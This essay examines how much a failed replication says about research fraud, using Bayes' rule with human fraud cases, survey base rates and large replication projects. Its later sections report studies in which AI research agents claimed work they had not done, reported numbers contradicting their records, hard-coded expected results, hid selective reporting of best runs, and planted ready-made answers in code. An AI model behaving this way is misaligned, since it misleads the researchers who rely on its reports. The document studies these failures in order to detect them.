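| Fujii | Other hospitals, without meaning to check him | Different patients or methods | At least twelve years | Statistical tests, a committee's inquiry |
| Stapel | A few psychologists, privately | Their own lack of skill | Several years, perhaps since the 1990s | Copied scores, his own admissions |
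| Gullis | Former co-authors, then Gullis | No excuse from Gullis | About four years | His confession |
| Ninov | Three outside groups and his own team | Beam energy or other conditions | Two years for element 118 | Data tapes and log files |
| Obokata | Many laboratories, then Obokata | A knack, missing details | About two months | Altered and reused pictures, DNA of frozen cells |
| LaCour | Two students running a pilot | A survey firm's special skill | Five months | A match with an older survey, the firm's denial |
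| Dias | Several groups, mostly for the second material | Extreme pressure, doubtful samples | About three years | Raw data, students' evidence, computer files |

The number of failed replication attempts has no obvious relation to how quickly a fraud ended. A dozen or more failures did Schön little harm, while LaCour's exposure began with one pilot survey. Publicly available evidence helped to expose LaCour and Obokata quickly, but it was not enough against Fujii, because for more than a decade nobody who could demand his records did so.

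In seven of the eleven cases, something was wrong with the random variation in the data. Hwang's team and Schön duplicated noise; Fujii, Stapel and Ninov reported too little scatter; and the numbers from LaCour and Dias were too regular in other ways. These problems can be found only by examining the original numbers, because a replicator's new measurements come with new noise.

Institutions sometimes combine replication with an investigation. The NSF Office of Inspector General's *Closeout for M96090025* (2021) describes a university that asked two independent scientists to learn an accused researcher's method and try to reproduce his results. After that inquiry, the university decided the allegation deserved a full investigation, and the investigating committee asked to test the researcher's own samples. Replication helped in this case because somebody had already made an accusation and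 had the authority to follow it up.

Replication also fails to expose forgers who guess the result correctly, as Fujii did about granisetron, and such guesses may be common. David Goodstein, who investigated misconduct allegations at the California Institute of Technology, found that forgers nearly always knew, or thought they knew, what an honest experiment would show. According to Scientific American's *When Scientists Sin*, he concluded that they almost always believe they are adding a truth to the scientific record.

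## How far a failed replication should raise suspicion of fraud

Some fabricated results replicate because the forger guessed right, but even failed replications exposed very few forgers, mainly because honest results also often fail to replicate. A failed replication can therefore be strong evidence that a result is wrong but very weak evidence that its author fabricated it.

### One failure in numbers

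Bayes' rule is the standard method in probability theory for revising a belief when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, which divide the probability that something is true by the probability that it is false. A probability of 2%, for example, means odds of 2 to 98, or 1 to 49. Applied to fraud, the rule is:

odds of fraud after the failure = odds of fraud before it × likelihood ratio

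The starting odds come from the base rate, which is how common fraud is before anyone considers the particular case. The likelihood ratio compares how often fraudulent and honest results fail:

likelihood ratio = P(failure if fraudulent) / P(failure if honest)

Here is an illustrative example. Suppose that 2% of published results are fraudulent, that 90% of fraudulent results fail when someone tries to replicate them, and that 50% of honest results fail too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 / 0.5, or 1.8, so the new odds are:

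(1 / 49) × 1.8 ≈ 0.037

Suppose that 20 of 1,000 results are fraudulent and 18 of those fail to replicate, while 490 of the 980 honest results also fail. The probability that a failed result is fraudulent is then 18 out of 508, or about 3.5%. Anyone who treated every failure as a sign of fraud would suspect about 27 honest researchers for each fraudulent one.

The assumption that 90% of fraudulent results fail to replicate makes little difference. If all of them failed, the probability of fraud after one failure would still be only 3.9%, and if forgers guessed well enough that just 60% failed, it would be 2.4%. The failure rate of honest results matters far more. If only 2% of them failed, the likelihood ratio would be 45 and a single failure would raise the probability of fraud to about 48%. Handler's confidence that science would detect misconduct makes much more sense for a field where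 honest results fail that rarely.

A duplicated noise trace, like the ones in Schön's graphs, is far stronger evidence of fraud than a failed replication. Suppose, again for illustration, that one fraudulent paper in five contains such a duplicate, and that one honest paper in 10,000 does because somebody mixed up two files. The likelihood ratio is then 2,000, and one duplicate raises the probability of fraud from 2% to about 98%. A duplicate is strong evidence even though most fraudulent papers lack one, because honest papers almost never contain one. But if honest mix-ups were more common, and one honest paper in a hundred contained a duplicate, the ratio would drop to 20 and the probability to 29%, so an investigator would want to find a second match.

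### How common fraud is

The 2% in the example comes from *How Many Scientists Fabricate and Falsify Research?* (Fanelli, 2009), which pooled seven surveys that asked scientists about their own conduct. It found that 1.97% admitted having fabricated, falsified or modified data at least once (95% confidence interval 0.86% to 4.45%). In twelve surveys that asked about colleagues, 14.12% of respondents knew of someone who had falsified data. That figure is not a base rate, because many respondents may know of the same forger.

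Fanelli thought that 2% was probably too low, because people are reluctant to confess even anonymously. Confirmed cases give a much lower figure, between one in 10,000 and one in 100,000 American scientists depending on how one counts, but they leave out anyone who wasn't caught. The US Food and Drug Administration provides a better comparison. After routine audits between 1977 and 1990, it found 2% of clinical investigators guilty of serious misconduct. Its auditors could see the data, which replicators usually cannot.

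Later national surveys disagree widely. Gopalakrishna, ter Riet and colleagues (2022), in *Prevalence of questionable research practices, research misconduct and their potential explanatory factors*, received completed questionnaires from 6,813 researchers across the Netherlands. An estimated 4.3% had fabricated data in the previous three years, and an estimated 4.2% had falsified data. The survey used randomised response to protect people who confessed. In a typical version, each respondent throws dice in private. Some throws require the answer "yes", others require "no", and the rest require an honest answer. A "yes" therefore doesn't incriminate anyone, but the researchers know how often the dice determine each answer and can estimate how many respondents committed the offence. The method is less reliable for rare offences, because most of the "yes" answers come from the dice and a few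 respondents who misread the instructions can shift the estimate.

*Questionable Research Practices and Misconduct Among Norwegian Researchers* (Kaiser, Drivdal and colleagues, 2021) reports on a 2018 survey that received 7,291 replies. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of respondents reported fabrication, falsification or plagiarism. Dutch researchers seem unlikely to be about fifteen times as dishonest as Norwegian ones. The protection the dice gave Dutch respondents may explain part of the gap, as may differences in who replied. At the institutions that supported the Dutch survey, only 21.2% of researchers responded.

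Survey estimates of falsification also depend on how the questions are worded. *Prevalence and factors associated with research misconduct among faculty*, a small survey of about 70 university staff in eastern Uganda, put the rate of falsification at 20%. Yet only one person answered "yes" to "Have you ever falsified data?" The rest of the 20% came from narrower questions, such as whether respondents had changed data before or after analysing them, and some of those changes may have been corrections.

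*Scientific Misconduct in Psychology* reports that between 0.6% and 2.3% of survey respondents in psychology admitted falsifying data, while journals had retracted only 0.82 of every 10,000 psychology articles for misconduct. It also found that Stapel alone accounted for 80.65% of the misconduct retractions in social psychology, so one prolific forger can distort a rate based on papers.

These surveys count people, whereas Bayes' rule needs a rate for results. Someone who admits to fabricating data once may have published dozens of honest papers, which would put the rate for papers well below 2%. But when editors at *The Journal of Cell Biology* checked 800 submitted papers, according to Fanelli, they found improperly manipulated images in eight, or 1%. (None of this research covers AI research agents, whose base rate has to come from tests of the agents themselves.)

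Since the true rate is so uncertain, it is worth trying several. This table gives the probability of fraud for the Norwegian rate, the original example and the Dutch rate for fabrication:

| Base rate | After one failure, if honest results fail 50% of the time | After one failure, if honest results fail 2% of the time | After one duplicated trace with a likelihood ratio of 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
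| 0.2% | 0.4% | 8% | 80% |
| 2% | 3.5% | 48% | 98% |
| 4.3% | 7.5% | 67% | 99% |

Even with the highest base rate, a failure in a field where half of honest results fail leaves the author very probably innocent.

### How often honest results fail

The best evidence for the 50% comes from SCORE, a project funded by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA. The New York Times (2026) reports that it started in 2019 and grew to 865 researchers. They tried to replicate 274 claims from 164 papers published in 54 social and behavioural science journals between 2009 and 2018, according to *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026). The teams used the original materials where they could get them, and other researchers reviewed each plan in advance. A typical replication had a 99.6% chance of detecting an effect as large as the original study reported, so small samples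 can explain few of the failures, unless the original studies exaggerated their effects.

About half of the papers, 49.3%, replicated, meaning the new result was statistically significant and in the same direction as the original. Fraud can explain very little of the other half. If 2% of the papers were fraudulent and 90% of those failed to replicate, then 49.9% of the honest papers must also have failed.

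The probability of fraud after one failed replication depends on what counts as success. The SCORE team tried 13 criteria, which gave success rates from 28.6% to 74.8%. *Evaluation of replication success*, a reanalysis from September 2026, notes that researchers still have no agreed way to choose among the criteria. With the other inputs unchanged, that range of success rates puts the probability of fraud between 2.5% and 7%.

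Earlier projects found similar or higher failure rates. In the best-known one, psychologists repeated 100 published studies, 97% of which had reported a significant result. Only 36% of the replications found a significant result in the same direction, according to *Meta-regression to explain shrinkage and heterogeneity in large-scale replication projects*. In experimental economics, 61% of 18 studies replicated. The New York Times reports that fewer than half of the results held up when a cancer biology project repeated 50 experiments on animals and human cells.

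These projects mostly chose prominent papers, which may not be typical of ordinary laboratory work. For *Estimating the replicability of Brazilian biomedical science*, the Brazilian Reproducibility Initiative (2026) instead drew its experiments from a random sample of Brazilian life science articles published between 1998 and 2017, and kept to three common techniques, as *A metric of knowledge as information compression reflects reproducibility predictions* explains. The techniques measure how many cells in a dish are alive, how active a gene is, and how anxious rodents are in a raised maze. Between 15% and 45% of the results replicated, depending on the criterion, according to AcademicJobs' summary, *Understanding the Scope of Reproducibility Issues in Brazilian Biomedical Labs*. Because these methods are routine, exotic equipment is unlikely to explain the failures.

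In sports and exercise science, collaborators in ten countries completed 29 replications and analysed 25 of them. *Reflections on Conducting a Large Replication Project in Sports and Exercise Science* says that 56% agreed with the original on whether the effect was statistically significant, but *Estimating the Replicability of Sports and Exercise Science Research* counts only 28% of the studies as successfully replicated. Clinical trials can also fail to replicate. *Reproducibility of Published Randomized Controlled Trial Results in Cardiovascular Surgery* describes an earlier review of 158 intensive care treatments, only 66 of which had been retested. Of those 66, 56% gave results inconsistent with the original trial.

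The organised projects are also more careful than most attempts to repeat a colleague's work. *Reproducibility and replicability in research*, a survey of 452 professors, found that among those who had tried to replicate someone else's study, only about 34% of the Americans and 15% of the Indians reported success. The rest had failed or only partly succeeded. These figures rely on memory and do not show who was at fault. But the students and small laboratories that could not repeat Sezen's reactions or Schön's transistors were in a similar position and could reasonably have regarded failure as normal. Szabo (2026), in *How to build reproducibility into scientific publishing*, cites failure rates of 80% or more in large preclinical projects. At an 80% failure rate, one failure raises a 2% probability of fraud to only 2.2%.

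Some kinds of work replicate more reliably. When laboratories ran the same insect behaviour experiments, 10 of 12 results agreed with the overall direction of the effect, according to *Testing the reproducibility of ecological studies on insect behavior*. If honest work failed to replicate one time in six, a failed replication would have a likelihood ratio of 5.4, enough to raise the probability of fraud to about 10%. But one of those laboratories had designed each experiment for the others to run. Someone working only from a published paper would probably fail more often.

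### Why five failures may count for little more than one

A single failure proves little, but surely several should add up. If five laboratories fail independently, the likelihood ratio is:

1.8⁵ ≈ 18.9

That raises the probability of fraud from 2% to about 28%, which would justify asking the author for the raw data.

But the laboratories are rarely independent, because they have all read the same paper. If it leaves out a crucial step, they will all leave it out too. A result that came from luck in the original sample will also fail to replicate in every laboratory, however good.

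The effect on the calculation is dramatic. Imagine that 30% of honest results fail in every laboratory, either because the paper omits some necessary know-how or because the finding was a fluke. The remaining 70% are sound, and each attempt to replicate one fails two times in seven, independently of the others. The overall failure rate for honest results is still 50%. But five failures in a row are now likely to come from the first group:

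P(five failures if honest) = 0.3 + 0.7 × (2/7)⁵ ≈ 0.301

If we also assume that 90% of fraudulent results are false and fail to replicate in every laboratory, the likelihood ratio for five failures is about 3, and the probability of fraud rises to only 5.7%. No number of further failures could raise it above 5.8%.

More replication attempts of the same kind therefore soon stop being useful. It helps more to rule out an innocent explanation that the failures share, as Hamprecht did when he made Gullis repeat his own experiment. Giving the work to someone trained in the original laboratory, or using the original reagents, does this to a lesser degree.

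### Whether the claim is false and whether the author lied

The same failure can be strong evidence against the claim. Suppose an honestly reported result has an even chance of being true, and a careful replication gives the right verdict 95% of the time. Half of such replications will fail, as in the original example. After one failure, the probability that the claim is true drops from 50% to 5%, while the probability that the author committed fraud rises from 2% to 3.5%. A scientist deciding whether to build on the claim should probably give it up, but the failure gives a dean almost no new evidence for accusing the author of fraud.

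Honest researchers can publish false claims in many ways. Journals prefer positive results, and a small study is more likely to produce one if chance has exaggerated the effect. In SCORE, the typical correlation fell from 0.25 in the original studies to 0.10 in the replications. A measurement may also be genuine while its explanation is wrong. According to *The Bayesian audit*, some later researchers found that the effect in Bargh's study of old-age words and walking speed depended on what the experimenters expected.

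Many questionable practices, such as hiding studies that did not work, fall between fraud and honest error. An earlier survey, cited in *Is something rotten in the state of Denmark?*, found that 33% of researchers admitted at least one such practice in the previous three years, while just under 2% admitted outright misconduct. In the Dutch survey, 17.5% said they frequently failed to submit sound negative studies for publication. These practices produce results that fail to replicate, and because they are so much more common than fabrication, they will usually be the better explanation for a failed replication.

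A failed replication may itself be wrong, which *Why Science Is Not Necessarily Self-Correcting* calls "false nonreplication". *Advancing the psychology of social class with large-scale replications in four countries* tested 35 hypotheses. In the United States, where most of the original studies took place, 56% replicated, compared with 50% in France, 45% in Switzerland and 41% in India. A French team that relied only on its own data would have rejected some findings that may well hold for Americans.

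### The experimenters' regress

Harry Collins developed the idea of the experimenters' regress while studying physicists who were searching for gravitational waves, the faint ripples in space predicted by Einstein's theory. In 1969 Joseph Weber, of the University of Maryland, announced that he had detected them with large aluminium bars that were supposed to vibrate slightly as a wave passed. Other groups built detectors and found nothing, but physicists could not tell from these results which detectors were good until they knew whether the waves were there.

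Collins contrasted this with his earlier study of people building a new kind of laser. None of them succeeded from written instructions alone, which showed how much tacit knowledge the work required. But there was no regress, because everyone agreed on what a working laser should do.

Bayes' rule shows how the regress protects an established claim. Take a physicist who is 90% sure of a result and thinks that an unfamiliar laboratory has a 50% chance of being able to do the experiment. A competent laboratory will succeed if the claim is true, and an incompetent one will always fail. The laboratory then reports a failure:

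P(failure) = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55

P(claim true after failure) = 0.45 / 0.55 ≈ 82%

P(laboratory competent after failure) = 0.05 / 0.55 ≈ 9%

The physicist still believes the claim and now has a very low opinion of the laboratory. Both conclusions follow correctly from the physicist's starting beliefs, without any loyalty to the famous author. Many people who failed to repeat Schön's or Stapel's work seem to have reasoned about themselves in roughly this way.

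The physicist and historian Allan Franklin replied to Collins that scientists can check competence separately. Weber's critics fed pulses of known energy into their bars and showed that their detectors picked up the pulses. They also found a mistake in one of Weber's computer programs. Weber had reported simultaneous signals from his own detector and another group's when the two recordings were about four hours apart. His analysis could therefore produce coincidences that could not have been real.

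Collins answered that an artificial pulse is a fair test only if it resembles a gravitational wave closely enough, and a determined defender can dispute the resemblance. He is right that no check forces everyone to agree, but an inconclusive check can still be useful. If a control experiment first raises the physicist's confidence in the laboratory from 50% to 95%, the same failed replication lowers belief in the claim from 90% to 31%.

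Neither side's argument addresses fraud. Weber's critics overcame the regress well enough to reject his claim to have detected gravitational waves, which they blamed on errors of analysis. Their failed replications alone could not have shown whether his results came from such errors or from fabrication.

### Festinger and Carlsmith's missing condition

Defenders of a result are sometimes right that the replicators have missed something. Festinger and Carlsmith's 1959 experiment, in which students were paid one dollar or twenty to call dull tasks enjoyable, is a good example. Festinger and Carlsmith did not know what the missing condition was either.

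When the students later rated the tasks on a scale from −5 to +5, those who had lied for one dollar gave an average of 1.35, those who had lied for twenty gave −0.05, and those who had told no lie gave −0.45. Festinger explained this by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their actions conflict with their beliefs. Twenty dollars was a good enough reason to lie but one dollar was not, so the students paid one dollar reduced their discomfort by deciding that the tasks had been fairly enjoyable.

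Some later experiments found the opposite, with larger payments changing people's attitudes more. In 1967 Darwyn Linder, Joel Cooper and Edward Jones varied how free people felt to refuse, and found that the smaller payment had more effect when people felt free and the larger one had more effect when they did not. In 1970 Cooper and Stephen Worchel found that it also mattered whether the listener believed the lie. These failed replications helped psychologists refine the theory, and it would have been wrong to take them as a sign of fraud.

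A forger can also blame a failed replication on a missing condition, so that explanation is more credible when other people can test it. Linder and his colleagues could make the effect appear or reverse by changing one instruction. Schön's advice to people trying to replicate his results never gave them that control. The defence is much weaker if nobody can specify the missing condition after several years of trying.

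Even a condition that once passed this test can come into doubt. In 2024 a collaboration of 39 laboratories led by psychologist David Vaidis asked nearly 4,900 people to write essays, most of them arguing against their own opinions. Attitudes did not differ significantly between those who felt free to refuse and those who did not. The experiment used essays rather than lies about a dull task, so it does not settle what happened in 1959, but it shows that honest disagreement about replication can last for decades.

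### When a whole career fails to replicate

Stroebe, Postmes and Spears credited replication with exposing few of their forty frauds, but they still grant that repeated failures across one researcher's work should raise suspicion. If ten different findings by the same person all fail, and the failures are independent, the likelihood ratio is 1.8¹⁰, or about 357, which raises the probability of fraud from 2% to 88%.

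Failures to replicate ten different findings are more independent than ten failures to replicate one finding, because a single fluke or missing instruction cannot explain them all. They can still share a cause if every finding relies on the same difficult technique, as Schön's superconductors relied on his oxide layer. Whoever counts the failures should also choose the ten findings before seeing the replication results, because people remember a notorious colleague's failures and forget the results that held up.

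The 88% is too high for another reason, which is that honest researchers are not all alike. Say that 2% of researchers are forgers, whose results fail 90% of the time. Another 10% are careless or report selectively, and their results fail 80% of the time. The other 88% are careful, and theirs fail 45% of the time. After ten failures out of ten, the probabilities are:

| Kind of researcher | Before the ten failures | After them |
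|---|---|---|
| Forger | 2% | 39% |
| Careless or selective | 10% | 60% |
| Careful | 88% | 2% |

These numbers are again illustrative, but ten failures support a much firmer response than one does. A university that learned of such a record would have good reason to examine the researcher's data, even though carelessness would still be the more likely explanation. An eleventh failure would barely help the university decide between forgery and carelessness, because it would be only 1.125 times as likely for a forger as for a careless researcher. The original data from even one of the ten studies could distinguish the two explanations much more quickly.

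## What repeating an AI agent's research can reveal

Research agents are AI systems that plan and run experiments, analyse the results and write them up with little human help. They misreport results far more often than human researchers commit fraud, so one failed replication is much stronger evidence against an agent's report than against a human researcher's. Agents also do most of their work in software, which other people can rerun. Rerunning it is usually the quickest way to repeat the work, but it misses some of the most serious fabrication.

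### How often agents misreport their work

In an early and much-cited study, *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues reported in May 2025 that coding agents produced "fabricated or invalidated" results in about 80% of cases, often by supplying numbers after a program had failed to run. They collected 201 research tasks from workshops at three leading machine learning conferences and tested AI models on four stages of research, from having an idea to writing the paper. Only one agent did the experiments, and it worked on ten of the tasks. It was Claude Code, running Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the AI company Anthropic released in early 2025.

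If the 80% refers to those ten tasks, it means eight of them, and the true rate could be from about 44% to 97%. The phrase "fabricated or invalidated" covers both invented results and real ones from a badly run experiment.

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, October 2026) reports a larger and harder test of newer agents. Ten scientists, most of them from US national laboratories, proposed unpublished follow-ups to their own papers, giving 15 problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. For each problem, nine agents received the original paper, its code and data, and a written list of the scientist's requirements. They had no time limit and up to five rounds to finish. An AI judge compared each of the 135 resulting papers with the agent's code and logs, and 114 of them (84%) failed at least one integrity check.

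The table shows how many of each agent's 15 papers failed, and how many failed for two of the more serious reasons.

| Agent's model | Failed any integrity check | Claimed work it had not completed | Reported numbers that contradicted its records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15 | 9 | 12 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15 | 11 | 14 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11 | 2 | 5 |
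| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 15 | 9 | 13 |
| Kimi K3 | 15 | 12 | 14 |
| GLM-5.3 | 15 | 11 | 11 |

A paper had to pass every integrity check. Requiring only 90% of the checks would have changed little, since 104 papers would still have failed. The choice of judge matters more. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, was also the best-scoring model, so it graded its own papers. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) had a model from another company regrade 30 of the papers. The second judge ranked the companies' agents in the same order but passed twice as many papers.

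Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numerical claims from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did exist in the agent's files, but came from a different experiment, measure or run. Only the remaining fifth could be fabrication in the strict sense. Attaching a real number to the wrong experiment is closer to falsification, although none of these counts required showing that an agent meant to mislead anyone.

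Agents can also mislead readers with correct numbers. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a 2026 study called InnovationEval, in which agents ran many nearly identical training runs and submitted the best result for each data set. The agents mentioned this selection only in passing or not at all, and little of the claimed improvement remained once the researcher removed the effect of the selection.

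### Three ways to repeat the work

Suppose an agent reports that a program correctly classifies 91% of a set of chest X-rays. The claim could be false for several reasons, each of which needs a different check. The program might have crashed, and the agent might have typed 91% into the paper anyway. The program might be written to print 91% whatever happens. Or the agent might have failed to download the doctors' diagnoses and made up its own.

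| Check | What somebody repeats | What it can expose | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun | The original code on the original data | Numbers the code never produced | Fixed outputs, invented data, selected runs |
| Fresh implementation | The published method, with new code on the same data | Fixed outputs, code that does not match the paper, many bugs | Invented data, mistakes that both programmers make |
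| Test on new data | The published method on data from another source | Invented data, results peculiar to one data set | A false report that happens to be right |

A rerun will expose a number reported from a crashed program, because the program will crash again or produce a different number. But if the code is hard-coded to print 91%, a rerun will print 91% too, just as an honest student would find real product in a flask that Sezen had spiked. Lee and colleagues found hard-coded results in only two of their 135 papers, so the practice may be fairly rare in what agents submit, at least when they know that a judge will read the code.

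The more common error, reporting a number from the wrong experiment, can also go unnoticed in a rerun. A large experiment may print thousands of numbers, so someone who only checks whether 91% appears among them may well find it. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues searched the agents' original files this way, the search accepted between 87% and 95% of the misattributed numbers. Whoever does the rerun has to establish which run should have produced the number and compare the paper with that run alone.

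In a fresh implementation, somebody writes new code from the paper's description, ideally without looking at the original. The new code would expose the instruction to print 91%, because nobody would think to include it. It can also reveal that the agent's code did something different from what the paper describes, a fault the judge found in 90 of the 135 papers.

A fresh implementation can even cast doubt on results that an agent selected from many honest runs. Suppose the agent trained the same model 20 times, each with a different random seed (a number that fixes the program's random choices), and reported only the best score. A rerun with the winning seed should reproduce that score exactly, but one run with a new seed has only a 1 in 21 chance of beating it, since each of the 21 runs is equally likely to be the best.

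If the agent invented the diagnoses and shared them along with its code, both of these checks may succeed, because they use the same false data. To catch this, somebody has to test the result on other X-rays with diagnoses from real doctors. That check is also the most likely to fail for innocent reasons, since another hospital will have different patients and equipment.

New data may be necessary even when nobody has fabricated data. Fa and Culjak (2026), in *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, gave two agents data from the same 2017–2018 US health survey. They told one to find evidence that people with more vitamin D in their blood have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both agents had to make choices that an epidemiologist could defend, such as which people to include and which other factors to adjust for.

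Both agents found what they were told to find. The first reported that an extra 10 nanomoles of vitamin D per litre of blood was associated with a score 0.045 points lower on a depression questionnaire (95% confidence interval 0.023 to 0.068). The second found a difference of almost exactly zero. Rerunning the analyses would confirm both results, as would a new implementation that followed the same choices.

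The two findings conflict less than they seem to. On the same scale, the second agent's interval runs from 0.050 points lower to 0.060 points higher, which includes the first agent's estimate, so its analysis was too imprecise to rule out such a small effect. But someone who read only one of the papers would come away with a very different impression depending on which one it was. Fa and Culjak argue that further analysis of one data set mostly adds plausible explanations, and that new experiments are needed to rule some of them out.

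None of the three checks can expose an agent that guessed the right answer without doing the experiment, as Fujii did with granisetron. Language models learn from a large share of the published literature, so they may guess well on familiar questions.

### What one failure shows about an agent

Bayes' rule works for agents just as it does for people, but the numbers to put into it are very different. Suppose that half of an agent's results are fabricated, in the broad sense that the agent reported something it did not obtain. This is a reasonable starting point, because the judge found false claims of completed work in 68 of the 135 papers. Suppose also that 90% of fabricated results fail when somebody repeats them. The odds before the check are 1 to 1, so if 30% of honest results fail too, the odds of fabrication after a failure are:

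1 × 0.9 / 0.3 = 3

That is a probability of 75%. If only 5% of honest results fail, the odds are:

1 × 0.9 / 0.05 = 18

That is about 95%. The earlier example for a human researcher gave only 3.5%.

The base rate depends heavily on the agent. This table adds the agents with the fewest and the most false claims of completed work. Their rates are rough because each is based on only 15 papers.

| Base rate | After one failure, if 30% of honest results fail | After one failure, if 5% of honest results fail |
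|---|---|---|
| 7% (GPT-6 Astra, 1 paper in 15) | 18% | 56% |
| 50% | 75% | 95% |
| 80% (Kimi K3, 12 papers in 15) | 92% | 99% |

The 30% is meant for a fresh implementation from a reasonably complete paper. It could easily be higher if the paper is vague or the replicator can run only a smaller version of the experiment. The 5% suits a rerun with the agent's saved data, random seeds and the exact version of every program it used. It could also suit a fresh implementation of a calculation with one definite answer, such as the number of solutions to an equation.

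For most reruns, though, the assumption that 90% of fabricated results fail is much too high, because rerunning the code reproduces fixed outputs and results based on invented data. If a rerun exposes only 40% of fabricated results and 5% of honest ones fail, a failure raises the probability of fabrication from 50% to 89%. A successful rerun lowers it only to 39%, compared with 12.5% for a successful fresh implementation on the earlier assumptions. Someone deciding whether to trust an agent's paper should therefore take a failed rerun very seriously but not be much reassured by a successful one.

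The 90% failure rate is also too high for many misattributed numbers. If an agent reports the score from one run as the average of five, the true average will probably be close, so a replication may count as a success. If half of misreported results fail to replicate, compared with 30% of honest ones, a failure raises the probability of misreporting from 50% to just 63%.

### Faraday's failures

If people cannot repeat everything that agents produce, other agents might do it for them. In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (August 2026) described how they trained an agent named Faraday to do this. They built Replica, a collection of 310 tasks drawn from 100 well-known papers on machine learning and its scientific uses, published between 1990 and 2026. For each task, they blanked out one figure in a paper, and the agent had to recreate it by doing the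 experiment with one hour and a seventh of a powerful graphics processor. If the full experiment would not fit within those limits, the agent had to run the most faithful smaller version it could.

Faraday is a fairly small language model that directs a much larger coding agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Falck and colleagues trained it on 242 of the tasks and kept the other 68 for testing. According to their AI judge, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, each working alone, on 73% of the training tasks and 60% of the test tasks.

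Even so, Faraday failed to replicate several results that Falck and colleagues were confident the original researchers had obtained rigorously and reported honestly. They rightly declined to treat any of these failures as a sign of a fundamental problem in the original work. Human researchers wrote these papers, and they rarely commit fraud. Even if Faraday failed on only 30% of sound results, one failure would raise a 2% probability of fraud to about 6% at most.

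The agents that Faraday competed against had a more troubling fault, which was that they sometimes wrote the expected outcome into the code. Falck and colleagues found this when they read the attempts in which Faraday had the largest lead. One paper describes a game-playing program called Voyager, which builds a library of skills by exploring and then uses them on new tasks. Claude Opus 4.8's best attempt started with a ready-made library that included the skills for those tasks, so its figure could not show whether skills learned in one place help in another.

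In another task, a rival was supposed to run an evolutionary search for a better coding agent, but it wrote in an agent and presented it as the search's result. When a small neural network would not train properly, Faraday's own coding tool similarly began to build the network by hand, but Faraday stopped it. These are the most extreme examples, so they do not show how often agents take such shortcuts.

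A replicating agent that fakes a match makes successes less trustworthy, but it need not make failures less informative. Take the fresh implementation again, and suppose that the replicating agent covers up one in five of its own failures. The chance that it reports a failure is then:

0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 if the original result is fabricated

0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 if the original result is honest

The likelihood ratio is still 3, so the probability of fabrication after a reported failure remains 75%. After a reported success, it is now 27% instead of 12.5%. This assumes that the agent is equally ready to cover up both kinds of failure. If it tries harder to match a famous result, the calculation changes.

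People also disagree about what counts as a good replication, especially when the new experiment is much smaller than the original. Falck and colleagues asked 20 researchers who had or were working towards doctorates to rank several attempts at the same task. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which compares two rankings one pair of attempts at a time:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) / all pairs

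The rank correlation is 1 if two rankings are identical and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. The average correlation between two people's rankings was 0.30, which means they put about 65% of pairs in the same order, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation between the AI judge's rankings and people's was 0.19, or about 60% of pairs. The judge's own repeated rankings agreed much more closely, at 0.66, but this consistency doesn't show that they were correct.

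Falck and colleagues deliberately picked tasks on which two versions of their AI judge disagreed, so people would probably agree more about typical attempts. But a user who treats Faraday's failures as evidence against other people's work needs to be sure that Faraday did fail, and in the hardest cases even experts would often disagree about that.

### Code that no longer gives the same answer

In *Reflections on the Reproducibility of Commercial LLM Performance in Empirical Software Engineering*, Angermeir, Amougou and colleagues (2025) found that computers often fail to repeat an experiment perfectly, although in principle they should. They examined 85 papers from two leading software engineering conferences in 2024, all reporting experiments with large language models. Human researchers wrote these papers, but agents do much the same kind of work.

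Of the 69 papers that used OpenAI's models, 18 seemed to come with complete code and data. Angermeir and colleagues could not run 13 of these because scripts were missing, the authors had not recorded which versions of other software they used, or OpenAI had withdrawn the model. Of the five they could run, they partly reproduced the results of two and failed to reproduce those of the other three.

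One of the five papers tested how well GPT-4 could translate code between programming languages. It reported an average success rate of 79.9% for programs written in Python. Angermeir and colleagues ran the experiment 15 times and never got above 56%. A gap that large might look suspicious in a case of human fraud, but the paper had not specified the version of GPT-4, so Angermeir and colleagues had to choose one. They had no reason to suspect dishonesty and said they believed the original researchers had worked to a high standard.

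Language models can also give different answers to the same question. In another of the five studies, GPT-3.5 looked for security flaws in code. Over 30 runs with the same instructions, the share of its warnings that were correct ranged from 50% to 82%. A single repeat of that experiment could therefore have differed greatly from the published result by chance.

The 5% failure rate for honest work is therefore far too low for experiments that rely on a commercial model. Three of the five studies that ran were not even partly reproducible. Five is a tiny sample, but if 60% of honest work failed, a failure would raise the probability of fabrication only from 50% to 60%.

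Developers of research agents could prevent some of these problems by keeping better records. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 automated research systems and found that 83% came with their code, but only 38% came with the random seeds or records of individual runs needed to reproduce a result. For most of these systems, an outsider could not repeat the particular run behind a published claim, even if they could run the program again.

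### How far the human cases carry over

The belief that their experiments took special skill to reproduce protected Schön, Spector and Hwang when others failed to replicate them. Good records would remove that excuse for an AI agent. If its code, data and software versions are all available, the result should not depend on who runs the code. An agent's owner can also order it to repeat its work at any time, as Hamprecht ordered Gullis to, and can watch every step.

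But a replicator who has only the paper faces a different form of tacit knowledge. An agent makes many small decisions while it writes code, such as how to treat missing values or when to stop training, and a short paper will leave most of them out. Falck and colleagues treat replication as good training for original research because the replicator has to work out the missing details by experiment.

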